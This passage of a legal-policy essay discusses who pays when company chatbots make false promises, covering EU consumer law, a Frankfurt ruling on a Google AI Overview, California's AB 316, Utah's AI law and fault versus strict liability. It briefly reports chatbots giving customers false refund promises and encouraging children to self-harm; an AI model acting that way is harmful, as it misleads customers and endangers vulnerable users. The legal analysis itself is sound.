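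European Union consumer law could limit disclaimers more directly. The 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a seller's obligation to honor commitments made by its agents. It is uncertain whether "agents" would include chatbots, but the concern behind the rule also applies to them.

A specific notice should work better than a general one. A customer who reads "Answers may contain mistakes" has reason to doubt every answer but no way to tell which to trust. "Our returns page sets your deadline, and this assistant cannot change it" directly addresses what the chatbot has authority to promise. The shop should put that sentence beside any reply about returns, with a link to the current page. Even then, a customer could reasonably ask why the shop lets the chatbot answer questions about returns at all.

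### An error that the context corrected

A company may also avoid liability if the rest of a reply corrects the mistake. In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused a group of doctors an urgent injunction against Google. An AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery had said that surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. The doctors argued that this was false and that the overviews were reducing visits to their websites.

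The surgeons sued under competition law, so they had to show that Google had unreasonably impeded their business. The court accepted that a false overview could meet that standard, especially on a health topic, but found that this one did not. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the finding that the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* instead describes the text as a false statement that the context made less serious. The court did not decide whether the overview counted as Google's own statement, so the decision gives no general protection to companies that publish AI answers.

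The point about context could help the shop a little. If the chatbot writes "You have 45 days" and the next sentence says "This applies only to loyalty members", a reasonable customer would understand the condition. A link to the loyalty terms would help much less, as Air Canada found when it relied on a link to its own policy.

### Laws against blaming the AI

Some legislatures have acted to stop companies from blaming their AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bans that defence. It applies to anyone who used the AI as well as to its developers, so it covers a shop that only rents a model.

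The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had more serious cases in mind than false promises. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by her office, quotes her on chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. But the bill's text is not limited to physical harm, so it could apply to a customer who lost money because of a false promise.

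Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep their other defences, so the line for a shop or a car dealer might fall like this:

| Defence | Does AB 316 bar it? |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot decided that by itself" | Yes |
| "The return deadline had already passed when the customer asked" | No, this concerns causation |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that answer" | No, though the company still has to persuade the court |
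| "The customer dictated the chatbot's reply" | No, this concerns the customer's own fault |
| "We never agreed to sell the car for a dollar" | Probably not, because it disputes the contract and not who caused a harm |

The last answer is an inference from the wording, and a court might see it differently. AB 316 removes a defense, but it does not create a new claim or make a company liable without fault. It would have blocked the kind of argument the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making.

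Utah's 2024 law on AI applies more directly to false promises. Under it, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. As with California's rule, the claimant or regulator must still show that the statement was unlawful.

### Whether care should excuse the company

These statutes leave open whether a company that took reasonable care should still have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, as it would under strict liability.

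The argument for requiring fault is strongest for general chatbots. In *Walters*, the court reasoned that if knowing a model can err were enough for negligence, its developer would be liable for every mistake. The head of the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division likewise warned that strict liability could discourage innovation while the technology is young. Companies also have more to gain from taking care when liability requires fault. AEI defends the *Walters* ruling on this ground, which it sees as rewarding OpenAI for warning users and working to reduce errors.

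That incentive depends on what courts accept as care. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to effectively set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it. A company could also satisfy a court with measures that do little for its customers, such as a retrieval system that searches outdated pages.

Strict liability makes more sense when a company's chatbot describes the company's own terms. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes 20 false promises in 20,000 refund conversations, each about a $120 coat. Honoring all of them would cost at most $2,400, and the shop would get the coats back. Having staff approve every reply would cost far more in wages. The shop saves that labor by using a chatbot, so it seems fair for the shop to pay for the errors instead of the 20 customers. A developer whose app answers questions about everything can't estimate its losses this way.

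Strict liability would still need an exception for obvious mistakes, or people would talk chatbots into selling them cars for a dollar. Strict liability could also make companies too cautious. If a shop had to pay for every false promise but seldom for a false refusal, it would have a reason to make its chatbot refuse more often.

If a chatbot's statement becomes part of a sale, contract law already requires the shop to honor it or pay compensation, however carefully the shop tested the system. The debate about fault mainly concerns false statements that do not form part of a contract. For these, treating the chatbot as a product may not help the customer much, even where that brings strict liability. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed refund.

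Customers also have difficulty proving fault because they can't see the system prompt, the retrieved passages or the company's test results. One compromise would be to presume that the company was careless unless its records show otherwise. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI, but in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw them.
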